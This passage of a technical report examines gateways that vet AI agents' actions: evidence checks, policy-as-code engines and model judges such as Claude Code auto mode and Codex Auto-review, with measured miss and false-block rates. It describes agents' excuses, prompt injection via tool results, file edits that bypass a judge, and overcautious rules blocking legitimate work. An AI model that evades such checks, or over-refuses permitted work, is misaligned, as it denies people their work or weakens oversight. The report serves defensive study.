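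The medical card uses confidence better than a bare threshold would. It doesn't let high confidence make up for a missing vital sign, and it sends low-confidence cases to a person. But it still assumes that the assistant is less confident when it is wrong, and research on overconfidence gives good reason to doubt that.

Mavračić checked that the example cards conform to the file format and its consistency rules. The paper describes how gateways would enforce cards and how stress tests would work but reports no measurements of either, so the thresholds of 0.70 and 0.8 are illustrations. The format makes the evidence list optional, so a card can pass validation even if one of its rules requires no evidence.

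### Stale, missing and forged evidence

Evidence that is sound when the gateway receives it can be out of date by the time the action runs. Bhadane and colleagues describe an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which is above the agent's limit, but the approval is still on file.

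A gateway can set a maximum age for each record. An order's original price can be days old, but its refund history should be no more than seconds old. Bhadane and colleagues go further and store every input that a decision used. If an input changes, the system cancels the permission and decides again.

The researchers tested this on 42 scripted cases, in which later events invalidated 15 approvals. The comparison version, which could not recheck anything, missed all 15. The version that tracked its inputs caught 14 before the action went out and the other one afterwards, when somebody had to compensate for the effect. It also sent 14 of the 43 proposed actions to a person, up from five. The researchers, two of whom give addresses at the vendor Runctrl, wrote the cases and chose the comparison themselves. A gateway that simply reread the current records before paying might have caught many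 of the same changes.

A narrower result may be more useful to a designer. In five test cases, irrelevant events caused 74 fresh decisions when the system cancelled permissions after any change to a case, and none when it cancelled them only after changes to relevant inputs. But if the designer forgets to list a relevant input, a change to that input will leave a stale permission in force.

Identifying missing evidence requires a precise definition of what is sufficient. In the design by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, each rule lists the types of evidence it needs, and only an acceptable item of the right type meets the requirement, so ten weak documents can't replace one approved change record. If required evidence is missing, the case goes to a person. Hiding an unfavourable document also brings no advantage, because leaving out required evidence can never turn a refusal or a review into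 an "allow".

This system decided 98.9 per cent of 60,000 synthetic cases correctly. Without the evidence check, accuracy fell to 71.3 per cent, and the system wrongly allowed the other 28.7 per cent. The researchers generated the cases from the same ideas about evidence that the system enforces, so the drop partly reflects how they built the test. On another 150 cases, which two people had labelled independently, the system allowed nothing it shouldn't have, but it held for review 30 of the 80 cases that both people would have allowed. Two general-purpose policy engines with equivalent rules also held 30 for review, which suggests that overcautious rules were the cause.

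Forged evidence is harder to catch by reading it, so the gateway should check where it came from. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that must collect signed statements from the patient-record system, a drug-interaction service and a licence register before it can prescribe a controlled drug. The signatures prevent the AI system from altering the statements. Like the gateway's own signed decisions, each statement also expires and covers only one intended action, so the system can't reuse it for another patient. But a signature doesn't make the contents true. If a customer uploads an edited photograph of an empty box, a signed upload record proves only that the retailer received that file.

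### Returning, refusing or escalating a proposal

Bhadane and colleagues use "require evidence" for proposals that are missing a record and "deny" for those that no record could justify. The $6,200 refund should be denied because it would exceed the limit even with perfect proof that the parcel was lost. If the $1,800 refund lacks only a reference to the complaint, the gateway should return it with a note of what is missing. Tests by Lin and colleagues support giving agents this second chance, because many agents stopped when they could still have obtained the evidence.

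Researchers disagree about what to do when evidence contradicts the proposal. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026), which covers agents that click, type and send emails, describes a gateway that blocks the action if evidence contradicts it, and asks for confirmation if evidence is incomplete and the action is reversible. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues send contradictions to a person. Blocking suits an email to an unverified address, where the sender can easily start again, but it suits a customer's claim less well, because the record contradicting the customer may be wrong.

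A returned proposal, like an explained refusal, can show the assistant what to change. If the gateway reports that a delivery record contradicts the reason "not received", the assistant may resubmit the same refund with the reason "damaged". The gateway should link the two proposals and require separate evidence for the new reason, such as a photograph. After a second failed attempt, the gateway should pass the case to a person.

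### The evidence for the $1,800 refund

The retailer might require these records:

| Record | Where the gateway gets it | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Order and charge | Order system | The customer paid at least $1,800 for this order |
| Refund history | Payment system | Nobody has refunded the order, and the customer has not disputed the charge with the card company |
| Delivery record | Carrier | The carrier has not recorded a delivery, and the promised date has passed |
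| Complaint | Message store, using the reference the assistant supplies | The message came from this customer and concerns this order |
| Permission | Identity system | The assistant and the person it acts for may both refund this amount |

The assistant supplies only the order number, the amount, the reason, a reference to the complaint and the order state it was working from. The gateway fetches everything else and doesn't request a confidence score.

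If the carrier last scanned the parcel at a depot two weeks ago, the evidence is complete and the gateway checks the proposal against the retailer's written rules, which may still require a person's approval. If the parcel is in transit and not yet late, the gateway returns the proposal with the date when the assistant may try again. If the carrier's system is down, the gateway holds the refund and repeats the query, because a failed lookup isn't evidence that the parcel is lost.

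Now suppose the carrier recorded a delivery on Monday at 14:10, with a signature, and on Tuesday the customer wrote that nothing had arrived. The driver may have left the parcel with a neighbour, or the customer may be lying. The gateway cannot determine what happened, so it escalates the refund and attaches both records, marked as conflicting. A staff member can ask the carrier who signed. If the carrier then corrects its record, the gateway fetches the new version and decides again.

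## Matching a proposal against written rules

Once the $1,800 refund has its evidence, the gateway compares it with what the retailer allows. The retailer's staff probably wrote that down for people to read: "The assistant may refund up to $5,000 for a parcel that never arrived, unless the customer is disputing the charge with their card company." A policy engine needs the same sentence as code. Engineers call this approach policy as code. The rules sit in their own files, so staff can review, test and change them without touching the assistant or the payment system. (A language model can also apply a policy written in plain English, which the next section covers.)

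### From a sentence to a rule

In Cedar, Amazon's policy language, the sentence could become two rules:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-assistant",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.amount_cents <= 500000 &&
  context.reason_code == "not_received"
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { resource.disputed };
```

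Each rule specifies an actor, an action and the thing acted on, which here is an order. The "when" clause tests facts that the gateway supplies, such as the amount in cents.

Whoever writes the code has to make choices that the sentence left open. A refund of exactly $5,000 passes because the code uses "less than or equal to". The limit applies to each refund, so two refunds of $3,000 on one order would also pass. The sentence implies that the retailer pays in dollars, but the code doesn't check the currency, so it would permit a refund of £5,000. Both somebody who knows Cedar and somebody who knows the refund policy have to read the rules.

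In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) use a language model to draft the rules by translating company policy into Datalog, a logic language from database research. They warn that the model may leave out a clause, add a rule the text doesn't support, or misstate a condition. They therefore check that every requirement in the text has at least one rule and that every rule has a requirement that justifies it. Software can also search the rules for contradictions and work out when they would block a given action, but none of these checks can find a requirement missing from the written policy.

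### When no rule matches, or two rules conflict

If the assistant proposes a gift card instead of a refund, Cedar denies the request because neither rule mentions gift cards. This default denial protects the retailer against actions its staff never thought about. Allowing whatever no rule forbids is easier to add to a system already in use, but it lets through every action the staff forgot. Palumbo and colleagues leave the choice to whoever deploys their engine.

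If the $1,800 refund is for a disputed order, both Cedar rules match and conflict. Cedar then applies the prohibition, an approach called deny-overrides that Palumbo and colleagues also use. It prevents anyone from accidentally cancelling a prohibition by adding a new permission. Other languages give the rule-writer more choice. Raghav and colleagues list "combining algorithms", methods for settling such conflicts, among the features of the older XACML standard.

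Neither default denial nor deny-overrides helps if the fact behind a prohibition is missing. Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false. If the dispute lookup fails and the gateway supplies nothing, a rule that denies refunds on disputed orders does not apply, and the refund goes through. It is safer to make the permission depend on a positive result, such as a dispute check that returned "clear", so that a failed lookup blocks the refund.

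### Versions and exceptions

Rules change, so a decision has to be judged against the rules in force when the gateway made it. Suppose the retailer lowers its limit to $4,000 at noon. A $4,500 refund that the gateway approved at 11:58 and the payment system paid at 12:01 looks like a violation unless the record shows which version of the rules applied. Kang, Yang and Amin (2025), in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, want each policy to have a version and the engine to log which one was active. The retailer also has to decide whether a new version cancels unused approvals. If the retailer lowered the limit because of fraud, the new version should cancel them.

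Kang and colleagues also propose that staff simulate a change before applying it. In their medical example, a hospital runs a revised diagnostic rule on five years of past cases. The retailer could do the same with last month's refunds and review every decision that would change.

Some cases deserve an exception to the rules. Suppose a manager agrees that a customer should get $6,200 back for a lost order. Raising the limit for everyone would be excessive, so the retailer could add one narrow rule:

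```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-assistant",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource == Order::"A-20533"
)
when {
  context.amount_cents <= 620000 &&
  context.now < 1791590400
};
```

The long number is midnight at the end of Friday 9 October 2026 (UTC), in seconds since 1970. The exception expires then, even if nobody deletes it. If the customer disputes the charge before that time, the prohibition still blocks the refund. Kang and colleagues call for exceptions like this, which are time-limited, approved in advance and logged.

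The exception works only because the retailer put its $5,000 limit in a permission. If it had written "forbid any refund above $5,000", no added permission could have overridden it. Limits that managers may sometimes waive therefore belong in permissions, with prohibitions kept for those that nobody may waive.

### Duties attached to an "allow"

An "allow" can come with conditions about what else must happen. Raghav and colleagues write this as:

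Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ)

q is the request, Π is the set of rules, d is the decision, and Γ is the set of duties the rules attach to that decision. For the $1,800 refund, d might be "allow" and Γ might contain the duties to write a log entry, email the customer, and open a claim with the carrier.

Each duty needs a deadline and a plan for failure. The gateway should write the log entry before the refund is paid, and if it can't, the enforcement point should refuse the refund. The carrier claim can wait until after the refund. If the claim fails, the retailer should retry it rather than take back the refund, which would punish the customer for a software fault.

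A duty can also change the request. Palumbo and colleagues' engine can add a credential to a web request after allowing it, which suits a retailer that does not give its assistant the payment key.

### The Open Agent Passport, line by line

The Open Agent Passport is the specification behind the authorize function in the first section. Uchibeke divides each rule between two files, a "policy pack" that holds the conditions and the agent's passport, which holds the values, so two agents can share a pack and have different limits. His refund pack requires an amount, a currency and a reason code. It denies a refund if the amount exceeds the passport's limit for one payment, or if the currency or reason code is not on the passport's lists.

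The algorithm has 15 lines. The table follows the $1,800 refund through them, assuming the retailer has set up the passport correctly.

| Lines | Check | Result for $1,800 | Reason code if the algorithm stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Is the passport active? | Yes | The passport's status, such as suspended |
| 3–4 | Does the passport list this capability? | Yes | `oap.unknown_capability` |
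| 5–7 | Is there a policy pack for it? | Yes, the refund pack | `oap.fail_closed` |
| 8–9 | Does the passport's assurance level reach the pack's minimum? | Yes, both are L2 | `oap.assurance_insufficient` |
| 10–12 | Does the refund break any rule? | No | The code of the first broken rule, such as `oap.limit_exceeded` |
| 13–14 | Does the passport require approval? | If so, escalate | `oap.approval_required` |
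| 15 | No check remains | Otherwise, allow | `oap.allowed` |

The capability check in lines 3 and 4 is easy to get wrong. The paper's sample passport lists fetching web pages, reading files and charging payments, but not refunds. With that passport, the algorithm would deny all three of the retailer's refunds before checking the amounts.

The assurance level in lines 8 and 9 records how thoroughly somebody has verified the identity behind the passport. L0 means the agent's owner only declared it. L1 requires a verified email address, L2 a GitHub account and L3 an internet domain. Two versions of L4 require official identity documents or financial records. The refund pack requires only L2, but a retailer would probably want stronger verification than a GitHub account for software that pays out money.

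The algorithm denies the $6,200 refund at lines 10 to 12. It stops at the first broken rule, so a refund that breaks three rules gets one reason code. Kang and colleagues instead describe a fictional bank where an agent proposes a $2.3 million payment and the engine gives three reasons for rejecting it. The amount is too high, the destination is unapproved and the requester lacks authority. The engine also escalates the case. A full list of reasons helps staff investigate a refusal, but it also gives the agent more information about the limits. The gateway could log every reason and return only one to the agent.

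If the retailer requires approval, the algorithm escalates the $1,800 refund at line 14. The March 2026 reference version lacked this step, so a retailer using it should have tested that the hold it built itself stopped a payment.

Uchibeke limits the rules to comparisons and list-membership checks, with no loops, so every evaluation finishes. Evaluation is quick because a pack usually contains three to eight rules. However, the rules can't express some ordinary policies, such as his example of allowing a payment if the requester's manager has approved it, the account is in the same jurisdiction, and the amount is below a 30-day average.

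### Six refunds of $4,900

Suppose the assistant proposes six refunds of $4,900 in one day. Each is below $5,000, so the refund pack allows all six, and the retailer pays out $29,400. The sample passport includes a daily cap of $25,000, but none of the three rules printed in the refund pack uses it. Uchibeke is drafting a later version of the specification that keeps running totals for cases like this.

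A rule about several actions needs information about the earlier ones. Kaptein and colleagues provide for this in the policy function that the section on placement introduced. In their notation, the daily cap would be:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) = 1 if paid_today(Σ) + amount(s\*) > 25,000, and 0 otherwise

A result of 1 means the action would break the rule. The first five refunds bring the total to $24,500, and the function returns 0 each time. For the sixth, it adds $4,900 to $24,500, gets $29,400 and returns 1, so the gateway refuses the payment. A refund of $500 would still pass, since it would bring the total to exactly $25,000.

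The total has to come from Σ, the facts the engine keeps across all agents, because P contains only the steps of the current task and the assistant may well handle six complaints as six separate tasks. Other rules use P. One example from Kaptein and colleagues stops a high-risk agent from acting outside the company unless P already contains a human approval.

A few of their rules return a value between 0 and 1. If an agent has read data with a sensitivity of 3 on a scale of 5 and then tries to send an email outside the company, one rule returns 3/5, or 0.6. The engine combines the results of all its rules into one score:

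v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If one rule returns 0.6 and another 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. When every rule returns only 0 or 1, the score is 1 if any rule returns 1, which is the same as deny-overrides. The in-between values are harder to justify. The formula treats the rules as independent, so two rules that react to the same fact count it twice. Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments and call calibrating such scores an open problem. For refunds, the retailer can manage with 0 and 1.

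A policy engine without rules about sequences can allow harmful combinations of actions that are acceptable alone. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested an engine on 12 single actions and eight workflows of several steps. In one workflow, an agent reads records from a company database and then updates a project on GitHub, which could send the records to an outside service. With its full set of rules, the engine decided all 20 cases correctly. When the researchers removed the rules about combinations from a version written in ordinary program code, it still decided all 12 single actions correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight workflows. They designed the cases and the rules together, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the software follows its rules.

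The researchers also used rules to decide which tools an agent may have at all. Given each tool's description, its system calls and its behaviour in trial runs, the rules rejected six of eight malicious tools and none of the eight safe ones, though they placed restrictions on all eight safe tools. When the researchers added an analysis of the source code, the rules rejected a seventh malicious tool but also two safe ones. One of these was a legitimate administration tool that could run programs and capture the screen, which made it hard to distinguish from a malicious tool by what it could do.

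### Rules about what influenced an action

The order of events doesn't always show what influenced what, especially when several agents work at once. FORGE, the engine that Palumbo and colleagues built, therefore keeps a graph in which each message, tool call and result points to later events that may depend on it. Datalog rules can then follow the connections:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
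Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The first line marks any event that contains text from an untrusted source, such as a customer's complaint. The second passes the mark on to everything that depends on the event, through any number of steps. Similar rules, left out here, mark sensitive data. The last line blocks a message to someone outside the company if the message carries both marks. If the retailer's assistant read a stranger's complaint, looked up another customer's address and then tried to email an outsider, this rule would stop the email.

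Palumbo and colleagues compared agents with and without the engine:

| Test | What they measured | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service, 50 tasks | Tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer service, 114 tasks | Tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Drug-safety research, 15 runs | Database accesses without approval | 40 | 0 |
| AgentDojo, a test of attacks on agents | Successful attacks | 14.1% | 0.9% |
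| AgentDojo with no attack | Tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |

The customer-service agents had the company's policy in their instructions in both conditions, so the comparison isolates the effect of enforcing it. Agents completed more tasks when the policy was enforced. In the 33 combinations of airline task and model where FORGE blocked at least one action, success rose by 31.1 percentage points. This is probably because a blocked agent receives an explanation and can correct its mistake, whereas a wrong cancellation or booking that goes through makes the task fail. The effect varied by model. On airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 63 to 77.5 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 82.5 to 81 per cent.

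On AgentDojo, the rules cut successful attacks to under 1 per cent but also stopped many legitimate tasks. A stricter policy, which blocked any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted content, cut successful attacks to 0.6 per cent, but the agent completed only 33.2 per cent of ordinary tasks. That policy would be useless to the retailer, whose assistant routinely reads complaints from strangers. The tests used GPT-4o, an old model, so attack rates may differ with newer models, but the trade-off between security and useful work is likely to remain because it comes from the rules.

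Checking the rules took very little time. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the engine and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. Refusals added more time. In the drug-safety test, agents that FORGE blocked had to request approval and retry, which lengthened the average run from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. The average airline task lengthened from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds, and retail task times hardly changed.

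### What the Passport experiments measured

Uchibeke tested the Open Agent Passport through a public contest in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to transfer money. The contest had five levels with different rules, and the top level carried a $5,000 prize. By March 2026 it had produced 4,437 authorisation decisions in 1,151 sessions. At the first level, which had a permissive policy, 74.6 per cent of 788 attempts succeeded, compared with none of 879 at the top level, which had a restrictive one.

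The contrast is less informative than it looks. The first level allowed transfers to anyone, so few attempts could break its rules, and the check denied only five of the 586 that reached it. The top level gave the agent no permission to pay anyone, so a working check had to deny every payment. Uchibeke also let participants choose their levels instead of assigning them at random, and the top level attracted more persistent attackers. The result shows that the software enforced a ban on payments, but a useful gateway also has to let the right payments through.

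The same study measured a median delay of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 requests to the company's cloud service, with 99 per cent taking no more than about 77 milliseconds. Evaluating the rules took about 15 of the 53 milliseconds, and most of the rest was spent looking up the passport, signing the decision and handling the connection. The 53 milliseconds exclude the request's travel time to and from the service. Local checks took longer, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because each one started a separate Python process.

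A larger study followed in September. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, took 4,371 attacks that people had written for the contest and replayed them against 14 models from eight companies, with and without the check. The useful results come from the three middle levels, where the passport permitted payments to some recipients and not to others:

| | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Replays | 76,842 | 69,297 |
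| Replays in which the agent paid a permitted recipient | 28,380 | 25,370 |
| Replays in which the agent paid a recipient the passport did not permit | 140 | 0 |

This design fixes the main weakness of the first study. For 68,970 replays, Uchibeke compared the same attack on the same model with and without the check, and unpermitted payments fell from 105 without it to 0 with it. The check denied only 187 of the 25,640 attempted transfers it evaluated, mostly because of the recipient, so the drop didn't come from refusing everything.

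Even without the check, only about 0.2 per cent of replays led to an unpermitted payment, and five of the 14 models made none. All 140 of these payments came from 24 of the 790 contest sessions behind these levels, with 67 from a single session. Because the attacks cluster this way, Uchibeke calculates the uncertainty per session and puts the upper bound on the failure rate with the check at 0.38 per cent. A bank would still want to stop 140 wrong payments, but the data are not enough to estimate precisely how many a different set of attackers would cause.

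Uchibeke designed and analysed both studies himself, and his company develops the software used in them. He decided whether a payment was unpermitted by comparing its recipient with the passport, which leaves little room for judgement. He also released the data and scoring code so that others can check the totals. The bank was simulated and had one payment tool. Every request in the study came from an attack, so the results can't show how often the check would block an honest customer.

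### Mistakes that pass every rule

A payment to a permitted recipient may still be wrong, because an allowlist checks where the money is going but not whether the requester is entitled to have it sent there. In the September study, the model paid permitted recipients in more than a third of replays both with and without the check, although people had written the requests as attacks. Uchibeke did not try to determine whether those payments were justified.

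The retailer faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a customer whose $180 lamp never arrived asks for another one, because it was a gift and other shops have sold out. The assistant proposes a refund instead. The proposal passes every rule because the amount is within the limit, the reason code is valid and the evidence is complete, but the customer would still not get a lamp. The retailer could require the proposal to state what the customer asked for, but the assistant may have misread the request.

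Rules also fail in circumstances that the people who wrote them did not foresee. Default denial blocks actions the rules don't mention, such as the gift card, but it doesn't stop a permitted action when circumstances change. Suppose the carrier's scanners break down for a weekend and thousands of delivered parcels have no delivery record. Under the retailer's rules, a missing scan and a late date support a refund, so dishonest claims for these parcels meet the evidence requirements and the gateway pays them.

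Ravindran and Deochake write that "determinism is not the same as correctness". An engine that always gives the same answer will repeat any mistake in its rules. A broad limit can at least contain the damage, even if nobody predicted the cause. In the scanner failure, the daily cap would stop the refunds at $25,000, but it would also block honest customers' refunds until somebody found out what had gone wrong.

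## Using a language model to judge proposals

Suppose a birthday present arrived three days late, and the assistant proposes a $60 refund with the reason "goodwill". The parcel did arrive, so no delivery record can justify the refund. Under the retailer's policy, staff should make goodwill refunds "when we have let a customer down, in proportion to the trouble caused". A policy engine can compare $60 with a limit, but it has no field for how much trouble the delay caused. The retailer could write a rule that refunds 10 per cent of the price for each day of delay, for example, but this would pay a customer who didn't mind the delay and give nothing to one whose wedding dress came an hour after the wedding.

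Allowing every goodwill refund below the limit would be worse, because the assistant could relabel any refund that lacked evidence as goodwill.

Firms add a model judge, a language model or classifier that reads a proposal in context and decides whether it may run. It can consider what somebody asked for and whether the action fits the circumstances, which are hard to write as rules. The judge is less predictable than rules, though, and may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, say that OpenAI's judge "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". Most published evidence concerns coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, so only part of it applies to refunds.

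### How auto mode works in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a judge for the company's coding agent. Claude Code normally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three tiers and sends only the third to the judge:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run at once. So do actions that the user's own settings allow, except that auto mode suspends settings broad enough to let the agent run any code.
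2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the developer can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the judge, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, following instructions that are fixed except for three parts customers can edit: which systems to trust, what to block and which exceptions to make. In the first stage, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so this slower second stage is seldom needed.

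The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. An agent that has overstepped may write a persuasive excuse, such as that the user "implicitly approved" the action earlier. An attacker's planted instructions usually enter through tool results, so a separate scanner checks those and warns the agent about suspicious text. When Anthropic gave the judge both kinds of text, the judge did worse on a test set of overeager actions. When the company withheld the user's messages too, the judge missed even fewer overeager actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. Withholding tool results can also deprive the judge of evidence it needs. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the judge cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

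After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of trying to bypass the block. Three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, stop the agent and bring in the user. If no user is present, the process ends.

A retailer can't copy this design unchanged. In Claude Code, the user has authority over the project, so a request from the user can authorise an action. A customer asking the refund assistant for money can't authorise a refund, so the retailer's judge has to treat the complaint as a claim and check the refund against the retailer's policy.

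### Fewer false blocks, more misses

Anthropic tested each stage for false blocks (harmless actions the judge stopped) and misses (dangerous actions it let through):

| | False blocks, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions that the first has flagged, so it can release those actions but cannot block any that the first let through. These figures imply that it released about 95 per cent of the false alarms and about 11 per cent of the overeager actions that the first stage had correctly flagged.

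In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had consented to. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. A refund judge could similarly treat a manager's note to "look after this customer" as permission to issue a refund.

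The 17 per cent is nine misses out of 52, which leaves a lot of uncertainty. Wilson's formula gives a 95 per cent interval for a proportion p measured on n cases, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52, the interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. The first-stage figure of 6.6 per cent is odder, because it equals 3.4 of the 52 cases, which is not a whole number. Anthropic doesn't explain this, though an average over several runs could produce it.

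The interval also assumes that the 52 cases are a random sample of dangerous actions. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing, and those may also be harder for a judge to detect.

### What changed after March

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode. The company had added "hard denies", which are actions the judge should never approve even when the user asks, such as sending code or secrets outside. To carry out such an action, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard denies. Hard denies are firmer than the earlier instructions but weaker than a written rule, because the model has to recognise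 that an action belongs to the category.

The judge also gets more facts than it did in March. Before the agent uploads code, the software checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the software looks up what the command would discard. The judge still doesn't depend on the agent's account of the destination or of what would be discarded.

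Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, then tested the improved judge on those and on others that Anthropic had never received. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The second set is a fairer test, because Anthropic could not prepare for it. In that set, the improved judge caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those that the earlier version had caught. These rates aren't comparable with the 17 per cent, since Apollo designed its attacks to defeat the judge. In a separate comparison with human testers, covered in the section on human approval, auto mode let through 11 per cent of dangerous commands.

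Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks using planted instructions, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the latest Claude models with no permission checks, so the test provides little evidence of what the judge adds. Willison (2026), an independent developer, wrote that he would like more independent confirmation and that he was worried about attacks such as a malicious software package.

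In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, but it gave no new error rates. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Why an independent test found 81 per cent misses

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April on 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, delete stored files, delete code branches or restart services. They varied how precisely each request named its target, how many targets it covered and how much damage a mistake could do. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. The counts below follow from the paper's totals:

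| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Safe actions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| Actions the judge reviewed | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped the judge | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17 per cent comes from the last row. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the file that listed them instead. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder, so the judge never reviewed these, though the agent wasn't trying to evade review.

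Even among the actions it reviewed, the judge missed 70.3 per cent of those it should have blocked. The choice of scenarios probably explains much of this. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. In one request, the agent may cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s. Anthropic's cases were actions that an employee had found objectionable, and many of them, such as deleting a shared branch, are easy to recognise as dangerous.

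The two tests also define a dangerous action differently. For each request, Ji and colleagues listed the targets the agent was allowed to change and those it had to preserve, and counted any action outside the permitted list as unsafe. The judge did not have that list, and without the tool results it could not tell which job belonged to whom. Careless labelling does not explain the high miss rate. Claude Opus used the lists to label the actions, people independently labelled a sample of 50, and reversing all six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6 per cent.

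The judge missed 94.4 per cent of unsafe actions when the request covered a single named target and 77.6 per cent when it covered a wide group. Its decisions may have depended more on the size of an action than on whether it was permitted, although the mix of tasks explains part of the trend. The judge was stricter in high-risk settings, but false blocks rose from 9.2 to 34.8 per cent while misses fell only from 88.1 to 74.7 per cent.

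Ji and colleagues tested one model on invented tasks, and they say their rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's. Both rates can be correct for the same judge. Goodwill refunds seem closer to the harder test, because a fair refund and an overgenerous one may differ by only $40 and one sentence in the complaint.

### Giving the judge observed facts

A coding judge that reads only a command can also miss harm done by the program the command starts. For example, "make clean" may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, records what changed and gives the judge a short report. If the judge refuses, Caper restores the earlier state.

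They tested it on 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, each paired with a harmless twin that used the same request and command. The same judge model gave very different results depending on what it received:

| What the judge received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects a model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
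| The same, plus effects Caper observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions made the judge safer, but it still blocked most of the harmless twins. It could tell them from the dangerous tasks when it was given observed effects. Under auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6 per cent with no approval step, and it blocked 3.9 per cent of the twins. Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the judge and a GLM model as the agent, so the result reflects auto mode's design more than Anthropic's models. They built both Caper and this benchmark, and ran each task once.

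The retailer can't pay a refund as a trial and take it back if the judge objects. Similarly, Caper cuts off the network because a rollback can't recall data that has left. For a goodwill refund, the gateway can instead look up how late the parcel was, what the customer paid and how many goodwill refunds the customer has already had, and give the judge those records.

### Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex

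OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. It must request approval to do anything outside those limits. Since April 2026, a second Codex agent, Auto-review, has been able to decide these requests in place of the user. Auto-review cannot widen the sandbox and does not review actions inside it. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven.

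OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a judge that receives more information than Anthropic's. Besides the user's messages and the tool calls, it gets relevant tool results and the agent's progress updates to the user, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up without changing them. The extra information makes it more likely to detect whether the agent found a job number or invented it, but can also include an attacker's text and the agent's excuses. Nobody seems to have compared the two designs using the same model and cases.

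Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a single retry of a refused action, but Auto-review checks the retry too and may refuse it again.

Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of requests that users inside OpenAI had approved. This figure measures agreement with those users, who may have approved some requests carelessly. On synthetic cases, Auto-review missed 9.7 per cent of overeager actions and 0.7 per cent of three kinds of attack through planted instructions. When deletion and data tampering were included, it missed 9.8 per cent of attacks, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses not serious enough to block. Their testers also found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

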